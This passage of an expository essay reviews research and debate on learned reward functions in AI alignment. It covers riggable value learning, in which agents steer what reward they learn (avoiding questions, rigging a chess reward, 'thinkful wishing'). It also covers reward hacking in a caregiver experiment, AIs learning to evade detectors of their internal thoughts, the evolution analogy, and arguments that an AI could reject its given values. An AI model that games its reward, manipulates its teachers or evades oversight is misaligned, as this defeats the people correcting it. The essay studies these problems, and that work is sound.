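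In one example, the essay treats a value function as a utility function. It says that even in board games a planner lacks a perfect utility function, and cites AlphaGo's learned value function. But AlphaGo's rule for scoring a finished game was known and fixed. AlphaGo needed a learned value function to forecast the result because it couldn't search every line of play to the end. The example therefore supports the claim that planners need learned forecasts, but not the claim that they need learned reward functions.

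An agent that can predict reward may use the prediction for something other than seeking reward. The commenter gave the example of someone who refuses sweets because they expect eating them to reinforce a bad habit. A reward model used in training may not be part of the finished agent. The essay says agents without a planner must also use learned reward functions, but this is true only while they are being trained on rewards that nobody can compute directly.

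This objection doesn't affect the claims about fixed functions (3 and 4), because they concern what designers can write. But the first premise becomes an assumption about how the AI works. The commenter thought it unlikely that an AI would plan using a single utility function covering everything, whether learned or fixed. Someone choosing between two trains compares prices and arrival times without scoring the whole future of the world. An AI that planned like this would still need to learn how to compare options, but people could not correct all its aims by retraining one component.

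Another commenter pointed out that AIXI, a theoretical agent and the essay's standard example of a wrapper mind, has no utility function of this kind. It receives rewards through an input channel and learns to predict them. The sum of those rewards is a fixed function of its observations, and would keep working however the agent's picture of the world changed. The agent might seize control of the channel, so this isn't a good way to give it the goal its designers intended. The third premise therefore holds only for goals the designers choose. The essay mostly makes the claim in this limited form, and it accepts that a wrapper mind with a badly specified goal could still be dangerous.

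### A broken function and a coherent agent

The commenter also disputed the conclusion that a broken utility function would make an agent incoherent. The commenter argued that an agent making the best decisions by *any* utility function is coherent, so it would probably keep functioning and pursue some bizarre goal.

Suppose the garden robot has learned to score the path at −9 and the lawn at −15. None of its examples involved the pond, and the learned function mistakenly scores driving into it at +40, so the planner chooses the pond. If someone shuts the gate in front of the robot, the planner looks for another way round. The robot's behaviour is disastrous but coherent, because every plan serves the same goal. It would be incoherent if the mistakes kept changing, with the pond scoring highest today and the shed roof tomorrow. The commenter accepted that some functions might be that erratic.

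Experiments with reward models mostly support the commenter. The policy that kept apologising (until its training broke down) and the one that kept adding legal jargon each exploited a stable error. But a planner could search more widely than these trained policies and might find less stable errors.

All six premises are compatible with this objection, and the commenter agreed that a utility function should be learned. But the premises don't imply that a faulty function limits the agent's power. That conclusion would also need the premise that the function's errors are too unstable to plan around.

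The commenter also suggested keeping the learned function as a separate module with a planner wrapped around it, though this would be less efficient. The suggestion exposes a gap in the sixth step, because a learned function doesn't have to keep changing. Engineers could fit it to examples before deployment and then freeze it. The hope of correcting the function and the worry that it will drift both depend on learning continuing after deployment. The essay gives a reason to expect this, which is that a frozen function would stop matching the AI's internal picture of the world as that picture changed. That reason applies only if the AI keeps changing how it represents the world.

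The argument about generalisation has a separate weakness. The same kind of network may learn facts and values equally well on typical examples, but a planner seeks out the function's mistakes. The essay acknowledges this and calls it the real question. Experience also corrects errors of fact without anyone's help. If the robot expects an open gate and the gate is shut, it hits the gate. But landing in the pond doesn't show the robot that it valued the pond too highly, unless the household complains and the complaint changes the function.

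### Agents that choose what to learn

If the function does keep learning, the agent may be able to influence what it learns. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a design called a value learner, which starts with a probability for each of many utility functions and updates these as it acts. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, it judges a plan by considering each future the plan could lead to, and scoring that future by the utility functions it would then think likely. For a policy π, this gives

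value of π = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and R is one of the possible reward functions. The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions.

The term P(R | h) is meant to represent learning, but h includes the agent's own actions, so the agent can raise the total by acting in ways that make an easy reward function more probable. Unlike the fitness assistant, which scored future outcomes with its current weights, a value learner scores them with the reward function it will end up with, so it may favor a change that makes its task easier.

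Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when this is a problem for some types of agent and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) treated the problem more generally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, where "online" means that the agent learns a reward function and maximises it at the same time.

### A child with two parents to ask

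The main example is a child who wants to know which career to value. The child's only action is to ask the mother or the father, and the child accepts the first answer. The child adopts a reward function worth 10 if the answer is "banker" and one worth 1 if it is "doctor", because it is harder to succeed as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions on a learning process. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, so that the agent's actions can only help it find out. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible world μ, such that for every history

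P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over worlds. The weaker condition is *unriggable*. It requires that the average reward function the agent expects to learn, Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R, be the same for every policy π. The agent may still affect what it learns, but it cannot push the average in any direction. A process that fails this condition is riggable.

Which condition the child's process meets depends on what the parents would say.

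| What the child believes | Average reward if asking mother | Average reward if asking father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, on either career with equal chance | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, the child learns a fact by asking either one, but there may be no such fact when their answers are independent. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The right career would then depend on which parent the child asked, not on the world alone. If the child already knows that they disagree, asking the mother is a way of choosing to be a banker.

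Now suppose that asking the mother takes 1 point off the reward, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have given 10 instead of 9 by the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor reward function. The child has chosen an option that is worse by both of the reward functions it was deciding between. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never does this, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy do it.

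An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and then loses on purpose.

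They also prove that every unriggable process, including the one in the chess example, gives the same expected rewards, and so the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible worlds. So although an uninfluenceable process stops the agent from steering what it learns, it doesn't guarantee that anyone would want the result.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

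To see the behaviour in a trained agent, Armstrong and colleagues built the child's choice into a 4-by-3 grid. From the start, money lay one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money gave a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent, it gave each career a probability of one half. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up.

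They compared this agent with a "counterfactual" one, for which the right career was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They treated her answer as correct in every comparison.

When the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The standard agent walked to the mother first and earned 9.5. It already knew what she would answer, but its reward function changed only when it asked.

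When both parents would say doctor, the counterfactual agent earned 0.9 for fetching the stethoscope. The standard agent could predict their answer, but it expected more reward if it never heard it, so it asked neither parent. Its reward function stayed split half and half, and it took the money. It valued the money at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, which is 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it earned −0.1.

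With four equally likely combinations of answers, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent, which asked the mother. But judged by the mother's answer, the standard agent earned only 2.45 on average. This gap depends on treating the mother as right, whereas the standard agent's mistakes in the other two cases don't depend on which parent is the authority. In the first, the agent gave up reward to get an answer it could already predict. The second would have had the same result with the father's answer.

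The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a reward function written in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the function somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it is told to maximise what somebody *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging a message.

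This protection conflicts with the hope that people could correct an AI after deployment. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

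The agents in these results were built to maximise the formula above and knew how their actions would affect what they learned, so the results don't mean that every agent with a learned reward function will manipulate people. A robot in an assistance game also gains by asking questions, but its questions are about a fact about the household. It becomes like the child if it can choose whom to ask and treat the answer as settling the matter. A garden robot might then ask the teenager about the lawn and avoid the grandmother.

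### When the caregiver leaves

The difficulty is smaller if an agent learns a reward from people for a while and then carries on without them. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this case as a model of how children keep their parents' values when the parents aren't there.

The agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square, placed at random in each episode. Each step forward earned −0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent quickly stopped going to the square. This was the right response to its new rewards, since a four-step trip now earned −0.18 and turning on the spot earned 0.

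A second agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. Once the caregiver left, the network's predictions took the place of the missing reward:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the predicted reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. The network is a reward model whose output also serves as an intrinsic reward, though not a meta-learned one.

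This agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. Switching off learning when the caregiver left would also have preserved the behaviour, so the more useful test is whether the agent could learn something new. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, then gave them another 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and no caregiver. The agent with the internal reward did significantly better than one whose policy was frozen. It did not differ significantly from one that still received the caregiver's rewards, although with ten runs the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

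In this case the reward transferred better than the policy, probably because its task was simpler. The policy had to steer around five obstacles, while the reward network only had to recognise arrival at a green square, which looks much the same however many obstacles there are.

The agent could also learn to help. In another set of grids, a boulder blocked a second player's way to a goal, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached it. The agent learned to move the boulder, and after the caregiver left, it kept doing so with the internal reward but stopped without it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal, which is the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe.

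Results were much worse when the reward network was trained on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached the green square less and less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly gave high scores. The researchers call this reward hacking, the same over-optimisation that occurs with other reward models.

This bears on the claim that an AI's values should generalise about as well as its abilities because the same kind of network learns both. The reward network and the policy had the same architecture here, yet the policy exploited a reward network that had seen too little data. How well values generalise therefore depends on how much people teach the agent as well as on its architecture. In this experiment, each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the reward network's error by about a factor of ten.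 But the caregiver rewarded a single, clearly visible event and the agent could not influence what it was taught, so we can't infer much from either result about values that are hard to observe or teachers who can be swayed.

A child can also apply a parent's values to situations the parent never mentioned. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls getting a machine to do this the "value generalization problem". It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values derive from others, so software could infer a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. For example, if the household protects the lawn because it cares about living plants, a robot could infer that it should also avoid the flower bed. A single utility score for each outcome does not show these connections. If the proposal works, people could teach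 an agent with fewer examples, but a mistake about *why* they value something would spread to everything the agent inferred from it.

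## Human evolution as evidence about learned rewards

Natural selection produced people without anyone planning what they would want, and writers on AI draw opposite lessons from this. *AGI will have learnt reward models* presents human evolution as mildly encouraging, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat it as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

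Separating three stages makes the disagreement easier to follow. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, whether through a person's own children or through other relatives. Biologists call this success "inclusive genetic fitness". The favoured genes build an innate reward system, which makes some things pleasant and others unpleasant. Each person then learns what to want. The reward system can reward things that don't increase fitness, and a person can come to want things that the system doesn't reward.

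### Sweet taste in three stages

Baird (2015) explains in *Why do humans crave sugary foods?* that our pre-human ancestors had plenty of vegetables but little fruit, which has far more energy. A taste for sugar therefore helped them survive. According to the magazine Sapiens, the genes for tasting sweetness are hundreds of millions of years old, but many carnivores, which gain little from detecting sugar, have only broken versions of them.

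Those genes produce an innate reward. Newborns like sweet things without being taught to (Genetic Literacy Project, *Sweetness and bitterness*, 2023), and later learning can shape this response without removing it.

Suppose a piece of fruit contains 100 kilocalories and a drink sweetened with sucralose contains none. They taste equally sweet, so each gives an innate reward of 3. Sweetness was a good sign of energy before artificial sweeteners existed, but the drink gives the same reward as the fruit without supplying any energy, so innate reward can differ from fitness.

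Suppose Maria has decided to lose her sweet tooth. She drinks bitter tea, with an innate reward of −1 for the taste, although the sucralose drink is on the same table. Her choice suggests that she wants something other than what her innate reward favours, but doesn't prove it, because that reward covers more than taste. If her friends' admiration for her willpower gives her a reward of 5, the tea's total is 4, which is higher than the drink's. Nobody can measure a person's total innate reward, so the second gap is harder to demonstrate than the first. People who refuse an addictive drug are probably a better example.

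Contraception is mainly an example of the first gap. A couple who use it still get the innate reward for sex without conceiving.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares conclude

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers use gradient descent to repeatedly adjust a network's weights and improve its score, but they don't understand the resulting network. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the main worry in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that developers cannot reliably give such a system any particular goal, even if they choose a good one.

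They illustrate this with a story about two aliens who predict what humans will want once they evolve. One reasons that humans will care only about fitness, because selection favours it, and so will eat only nourishing food and have sex only to produce children. The other predicts that humans will have a collection of drives that used to go along with fitness, such as liking tasty food and caring for loved ones. The second alien is right, since humans eventually worked out how natural selection operates but still use sucralose and contraceptives.

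The book's next example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to delight its users so that they keep paying. Delighting users partly satisfies the preferences Mink learns, much as eating berries partly satisfies a taste for sweetness. Once Mink is powerful enough to have other options, it looks for whatever satisfies those preferences most, which might be strings of meaningless text. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could predict the details in advance. They expect a superintelligent AI to have equally strange preferences and to leave no room for people.

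The sucralose and Mink examples involve different gaps. Sucralose separates innate reward from fitness. In Mink's case, the gap is between a reward and a learned desire, because the company rewards delighting users but the trained system wants something else. The comparison therefore depends on the premise that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, with the training reward corresponding to fitness and nothing corresponding to innate reward.

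*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. It also gives a version of the argument that avoids this problem, in which evolution is like a loss function (a score that training is meant to reduce), humans don't want to minimise that loss, and so AIs won't want to minimise theirs. This conclusion is too strong, because one case shows that a mismatch can happen but doesn't show how often it happens under a different process.

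An agent can know which standard shaped it without adopting that standard as a final goal. Many people, for example, understand natural selection but have no desire to maximise their fitness. CoinRun could not provide evidence of this because its agent could not have understood what its training rewarded.

### The same history as a success

*AGI will have learnt reward models* points out that most people feel some empathy and would not destroy humanity for something like paperclips. It also calls humans "moderately aligned" with fitness, because our species has reproduced extremely successfully, people care about their children, and many would like more children than they have.

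According to the essay, this is impressive given how poor evolution's tools were. Selection worked through random variation in a small genome, received at most a few bits of information about fitness per generation, and could not control what each person would experience. AI developers can choose the architecture, control the training data, inspect the network and run large sets of tests. The essay concludes that a high degree of alignment should be possible in theory, but that nobody knows whether developers can find the solution in practice.

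*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures a species' reproductive success by how many copies of its genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the book's website. They note that sperm banks have to pay their donors, that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and that birth rates are falling. They also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually want it for their children, even though it would end the family's genetic line. If so, parents care about children and hardly at all about genes. They argue that an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about fitness would eventually invent its own equivalent of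 birth control, something that satisfies its version of kindness but is worthless to us.

A count of descendants measures how successfully people have spread their genes under the conditions so far. It can't show that they want to spread them, because it doesn't test what they would choose if they could have children without passing on their genes. The DNA treatment would test that, but it doesn't exist, so Yudkowsky and Soares are relying on a plausible prediction about what parents would choose.

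Both of these arguments are about fitness, which is separate from whether people care for each other, since a person can be kind without any interest in genes. People have similar innate rewards and usually grow up among other people, and many come to care about each other. This is evidence about how innate rewards lead to desires, and it is encouraging about AI only if an AI's rewards and experience resemble ours closely enough. The essay says AI designs may end up similar to the brain, but a similar learning system could still have a very different reward function.

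In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that kindness evolved partly because the genome is so small. It holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and must specify a whole brain. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, and it was simpler to make people who really were friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, so those weights can store a huge number of ways of seeming friendly.

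Yudkowsky and Soares see the narrow genome as part of the cause of human kindness, while the other side sees it as an obstacle that evolution overcame. Human history alone can't settle this, because it contains only one size of genome. Researchers could train networks of different sizes on the same cooperative game and then give each one a chance to cheat unobserved. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the mechanism, the smaller networks should cheat less, provided they are capable enough to recognise the opportunity.

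### Which part of training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope thinks evolutionary analogies describe the wrong process. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly disputes a prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour fails to keep up, but it also covers human values.

Evolution, as he describes it, works on two levels. Each generation of animals learns throughout life, and nearly all of that learning is lost when the generation dies. Selection then slightly changes the mixture of genes. If a human brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. All of those updates follow signals from the brain's reward circuits and from its errors in predicting what it will sense, and none of these signals measures fitness.

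Pope accepts that human values and fitness are almost completely misaligned. He thinks this result was easy to predict from two-level training, so it is no evidence about ordinary AI training, in which gradient descent optimises the network directly on the developers' chosen score. To repeat evolution's failure for the same reasons, he argues, an AI company would have to build an inner learner whose training signal did not depend on human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He calls this an insane way to build AI, even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

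He also disputes the usual reading of contraception. The CoinRun researchers trained and tested *the same agent*, but the brains of people alive today learned in the modern world, not on the savannah, so we and our ancestors are more like two separate training runs.

This is a good objection to treating contraception as a straightforward case of goal misgeneralisation, though some individuals did live through the change. A woman who was 35 when the contraceptive pill became available had learned her desires in a world without it. If she started taking it, the same person who had learned those desires before the pill existed was now using it to avoid having more children. Her case still doesn't answer Pope's main point, because her brain was never trained on the number of her descendants.

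Unlike the individual brain, the innate reward system passed from the old environment to the new one with little change. It still rewards sweetness, though sweetness is now a poor guide to nutrition. So Pope's distinction doesn't remove the first gap, but it means we should expect that gap only in systems where one process sets the reward function and a different process learns from it.

Pope concludes from this that we shouldn't refer to evolution at all when forecasting AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls that "quite a leap", since the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical cases. The objection is fair, since we can understand exactly why one bridge collapsed and still learn from it that bridges need testing. But such a general lesson supports only general caution, not the confidence Yudkowsky and Soares have in a particular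 outcome.

Others accept the analogy but match its parts differently. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution and human learning to in-context learning, in which a trained model learns from its prompt without changing its weights. This is close to the mapping that the story about Mink requires. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replaces natural selection with a breeder. Breeders look at the resulting animals and can change what they select for, although they too judge mostly by what they can see.

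Steven Byrnes argued that an automatic search like evolution's is unlikely to design the learning algorithms of advanced AI. *IABIED Book Review* summarises his three reasons: human engineers invented most of the algorithms in use, testing thousands of candidates by training each one would cost too much, and good learning algorithms are often simple enough for people to write. DiscoRL has since weakened the first reason, because an outer loop discovered its update rule. Despite Byrnes's reasons, the review calls the evolution analogy relevant, because reinforcement learning from human feedback also has two levels, the reward model and the policy trained on it.

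| Source | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning during life |
|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt |
| Pope | None in ordinary training | Gradient descent |
| Byrnes | Engineers' design work | Reinforcement learning |
| *IABIED Book Review* | Fitting a reward model | Training the final model on it |

### Byrnes on designing reward functions

If engineers take the place of evolution, they also have to write the equivalent of the innate reward system. Byrnes, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), argues that hardly anyone is studying how to design one. He is again writing about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, as he thinks the brain does, and he considers them much harder to align than today's language models.

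A reward function may be a tiny part of the code, but it strongly affects the result. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing them. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, such a program becomes very good at winning. If the signs are swapped, it becomes very good at losing, which in Reversi amounts to mastering a different game. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning gives a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how an agent can maximise it.

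Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience. Researchers interested in AI study how the cortex and basal ganglia learn, and they largely ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates most of the innate reward function. That function leads many people to feel compassion and follow social norms. He wants researchers to find out how, and then to look for a reward function that would make an AI care about people for their own sake. He adds that it would also be worth knowing if no such function exists.

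To show why the obvious answers fail, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, even though the first sounds much better, because a reward function can only penalise the lies it detects.

In the comments, one reader asked why anyone believes the brain has a reward function. Byrnes agreed that this is controversial and said much of the dispute is about definitions. Although the brain doesn't run the algorithms in current AI papers, it learns by reinforcement in the older psychological sense, in which actions that lead to satisfying results become more common. His argument relies only on this broad sense of reinforcement, but how well any finding about the brain would carry over to an AI depends on the details.

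Another commenter objected to his comparison between people, who learn to drive with little instruction, and self-driving cars, which took 15 years and billions of dollars to develop. People start with years of experience of the world, and engineers have spent a century redesigning roads around human drivers. Similarly, people learn compassion while depending on others who can reward them, punish them or leave. Some combination of innate rewards, brain and upbringing can make people kind, but we don't know how much the rewards contribute.

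A third commenter thought Byrnes had overstated the difference between his agents and language models. In the commenter's view, reinforcement learning plays a large part in selecting how a language model behaves, and its rewards increasingly come from written principles that another model interprets. If that is right, developers of language models face the same design problem, and could start by comparing how different reward functions affect the same model.

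### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Most AI reward functions respond only to an agent's actions and their visible effects. Byrnes calls these reward functions "behaviourist", and hypothesizes that the brain can also give a reward or a penalty in response to a thought.

Suppose Maria finds her flatmate's chocolate while the flatmate is away for the week. Eating it gives an innate reward of 3 for the taste. If her brain could penalise her only when she saw the flatmate's disappointed face, her total reward would be 3 and she would be more likely to steal again. But if the thought of the flatmate's disappointment is itself unpleasant, with a reward of −4, the total is −1 even if nobody catches her.

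Genes can't contain a description of Maria's flatmate, so the brain needs a way to recognise the relevant thoughts. According to Byrnes, the brainstem has innate detectors for things like human faces and voices. When they respond, another part of the brain learns which of Maria's thoughts accompany a person's presence and feelings. When nobody is there, this part stops learning but keeps responding. If it kept learning, it would learn that thoughts about an absent flatmate are never followed by a face or a voice, and her sympathy for absent people would gradually disappear.

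Byrnes presents this as a sketch that needs much more experimental data. If it is correct, it explains how a reward function could discourage lies that nobody detects. Engineers could try to copy the mechanism by training a detector on a network's internal activity and using the detector's output as part of the reward.

Maria can avoid the penalty by not thinking about her flatmate, or by persuading herself that the flatmate is on a diet. An AI under training could learn to evade such a detector in a similar way, because the algorithm would reinforce any way of representing the situation that the detector missed. Freezing the detector would stop it from losing its function during training, but it might no longer match the network's concepts once those had changed. *AGI will have learnt reward models* makes this argument about fixed functions in general.

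### What an AI's training would need to have in common

A close counterpart of the gap between fitness and innate reward needs an outer loop that selects reward functions by how well the agents trained on them meet an outer objective. Each agent must learn from the selected reward without direct access to that objective. Circumstances must then change so that pursuing the reward no longer serves the objective, and the outer loop must be too slow to adjust the reward.

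Experiments with meta-learned and evolved rewards meet the first two conditions by design, but they make far fewer policy updates per reward update than evolution did. Zheng and colleagues updated their reward function after every five policy updates, compared with Pope's figure of 1.2 billion for evolution. An agent that kept learning after deployment would be closer. If Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant made 1,000 updates a day and its user complained once a fortnight, it would make 14,000 updates between corrections. That is still far fewer than a billion, but it gives the assistant plenty of time to learn something the user doesn't want.

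Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits the comparison with evolution less well than *IABIED Book Review* suggests. Developers usually don't select the reward model by how well the policies trained on it perform, and they can refit it while training continues. But it can still fail in a similar way. The policy that learned to fill its replies with apologies got a high reward without the quality that the reward was meant to measure, just as a drink with sucralose tastes sweet without providing the energy of sugar. Experiments show this over-optimisation directly, so we don't need evidence from evolution to establish it.

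In most reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function trains the agent, and the agent can learn goals that differ from that reward, just as people's learned desires can differ from their innate rewards. This is called goal misgeneralisation. People keep receiving innate rewards throughout life, so a mistaken desire may eventually fade. But if developers freeze a model's weights after training, any mistaken goal stays until they train it again.

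Language models also differ from newborns in that they learn first from human writing, which could make the gap smaller or larger. They could pick up human values from that writing without having human innate rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can likewise predict kind words without being kind. That is true, but it shows only that prediction doesn't require kindness. To find out whether a particular model has acquired any kindness, researchers would have to test it in situations where being kind and sounding kind lead to different actions.

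## The claim that a capable AI would choose its own values

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training will leave an AI with goals its developers never intended. In "Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment" (2024), the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an AI with human-level intelligence could reject the values its makers gave it, even if training worked perfectly. The University of Puget Sound, where both teach, describes their wider project as inspired by the classic existentialists, who held that people make their own values.

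### From intelligence to freedom

Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with both philosophers, gives the argument in brief. In steps, it goes like this.

1. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would have the intellectual capacities of a person.
2. Those capacities include the ones that a person needs in order to be free.
3. Freedom includes the freedom to reject values that came from somebody else.
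4. An artificial general intelligence could therefore reject the values we gave it.
5. So nobody can align its values with ours.

The last step is the weakest. The fourth step rules out guaranteeing that an AI will never abandon our values, but an AI could still hold those values and act on them, just as an accountant who could steal from her clients may never do it. Most clients would be satisfied with that. If alignment requires only that an AI hold our values and act on them, the argument also needs the premise that an AI free to reject our values probably would.

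The second step also covers two different abilities. One is thinking about your values, which includes imagining other values and weighing the reasons for them. This probably comes with general intelligence, and language models can already write competent essays for and against almost any value. The other is making yourself want what you have decided to want. Intelligent people often lack this ability. For example, someone can conclude that they ought to enjoy running and still hate it years later.

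An AI's ability to revise its values depends largely on what it has access to. If its developers have frozen its weights, its conclusions won't change the network, although notes it writes to itself might influence later sessions. An AI that could retrain itself would have more control over what it wants than any person has. Two AIs could therefore be equally intelligent even though only one of them can revise its values.

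There is little evidence that current models would use such an ability. The agents that Szeider left without a task picked their own topics, but none was shown to choose a final goal. If anything, the larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested preferred to keep their existing values. An agent would also need a motive to reject its values, and it isn't obvious where that motive could come from except those same values.

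### Why final values seem impossible to learn

In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) turns this into an argument that no system can learn its final values. The argument has roots in Aristotle and David Hume.

He first distinguishes learning from mere change. If a cosmic ray or a blow from a hammer rearranges your brain, you haven't learned anything, even if you think better afterwards. Learning requires feedback that measures how far things are from how they should be, by a standard the system already has. If a system adjusts a goal because the goal did badly by some standard, then it was pursuing that goal as a means of meeting the standard, and the standard was already its final goal.

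Experience can correct an instrumental goal but not a final goal, because only the instrumental goal contains a guess about what it is good for. The goal "gather the purple berries" contains the guess that purple berries are nourishing, which experience can show to be wrong. AlphaZero also learned from experience to value its queen, and it will still sacrifice the queen to win.

The same reasoning applies to choosing values. Petersen's example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who gives up hoarding wealth to spread good cheer. If Scrooge had a reason to change, he already cared about something that hoarding wasn't giving him, so he didn't reject all his values. If he had no reason, the change looks more like the hammer blow than an exercise of intelligence.

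An existentialist could accept the second description and say that such a choice is still free and still his. The risk would then remain, because nobody could predict what an AI would choose for no reason. But this would weaken the link with intelligence in the second step, since a stupid agent can also change for no reason.

Petersen's argument limits how an agent can change its own final values by reasoning, but it doesn't show that those values are permanent. During training, the training algorithm uses a measure of error that the agent need not share. The CoinRun agent came to run right through updates that its own goals didn't direct. Further training could likewise replace an AI's final values without the AI learning or choosing anything in Petersen's sense.

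### Vague goals and Scrooge's happiness

Petersen thinks a system can learn final values in one important sense. He begins with a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, based on Dewey's value learner. In this proposal, the AI has a fixed goal and learns what that goal requires, like the robot in an assistance game. The goal might be to realise whatever values are described in a sealed envelope.

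Scrooge may have been in the same position: perhaps he always wanted to be happy and was wrong about what happiness consisted of. Petersen is willing to count this as learning a final value, because Scrooge made a vague goal more specific. Some moral philosophers, called specificationists, think people reason about their ultimate ends this way.

Petersen proposes that coherence decides between two ways of making a goal specific. The AI's beliefs shape the goal, but it forms many of those beliefs in order to achieve the goal. Someone who wants grapes that are out of reach can look for a ladder or stop wanting the grapes, depending on which fits better with everything else they believe and want. He compares this to planning the tables at a wedding, where you try to seat friends together and enemies apart, and no single guest's wishes settle the plan. He accepts that maximum coherence would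 then be the agent's one fixed and unlearnable goal.

An agent can also cheat by changing its goals to match what it can easily get, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing." The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example did this by choosing to ask whichever parent would name the easier career.

### Blending simple values

Coherence alone doesn't give an AI anything to want, so Petersen proposes starting it with several simple values that together point to a complex one. A machine rewarded only for seeing paperclips could tape a photograph of them over its camera. If its reward also depends on feeling wire pass through and hearing paperclips land on the pile, he argues, it is more plausible to say that it wants to make paperclips. He thinks evolution did something similar by giving people separate rewards for eating, sex and caring for children.

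Somebody still has to decide how the simple values combine. Petersen's example is Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored ten objectives and weighed them. Petersen imagines a version with three objectives, where the choice depends on the weights given to research, comfort and culture.

| Offer | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Average with weights 5, 3, 2 | Average with weights 3, 3, 4 |
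|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

Petersen argues that people agonise over such choices because they think some weightings really are better for them than others. He takes this as a sign that they have a further, vaguer value, such as happiness, which the simple values only partly capture.

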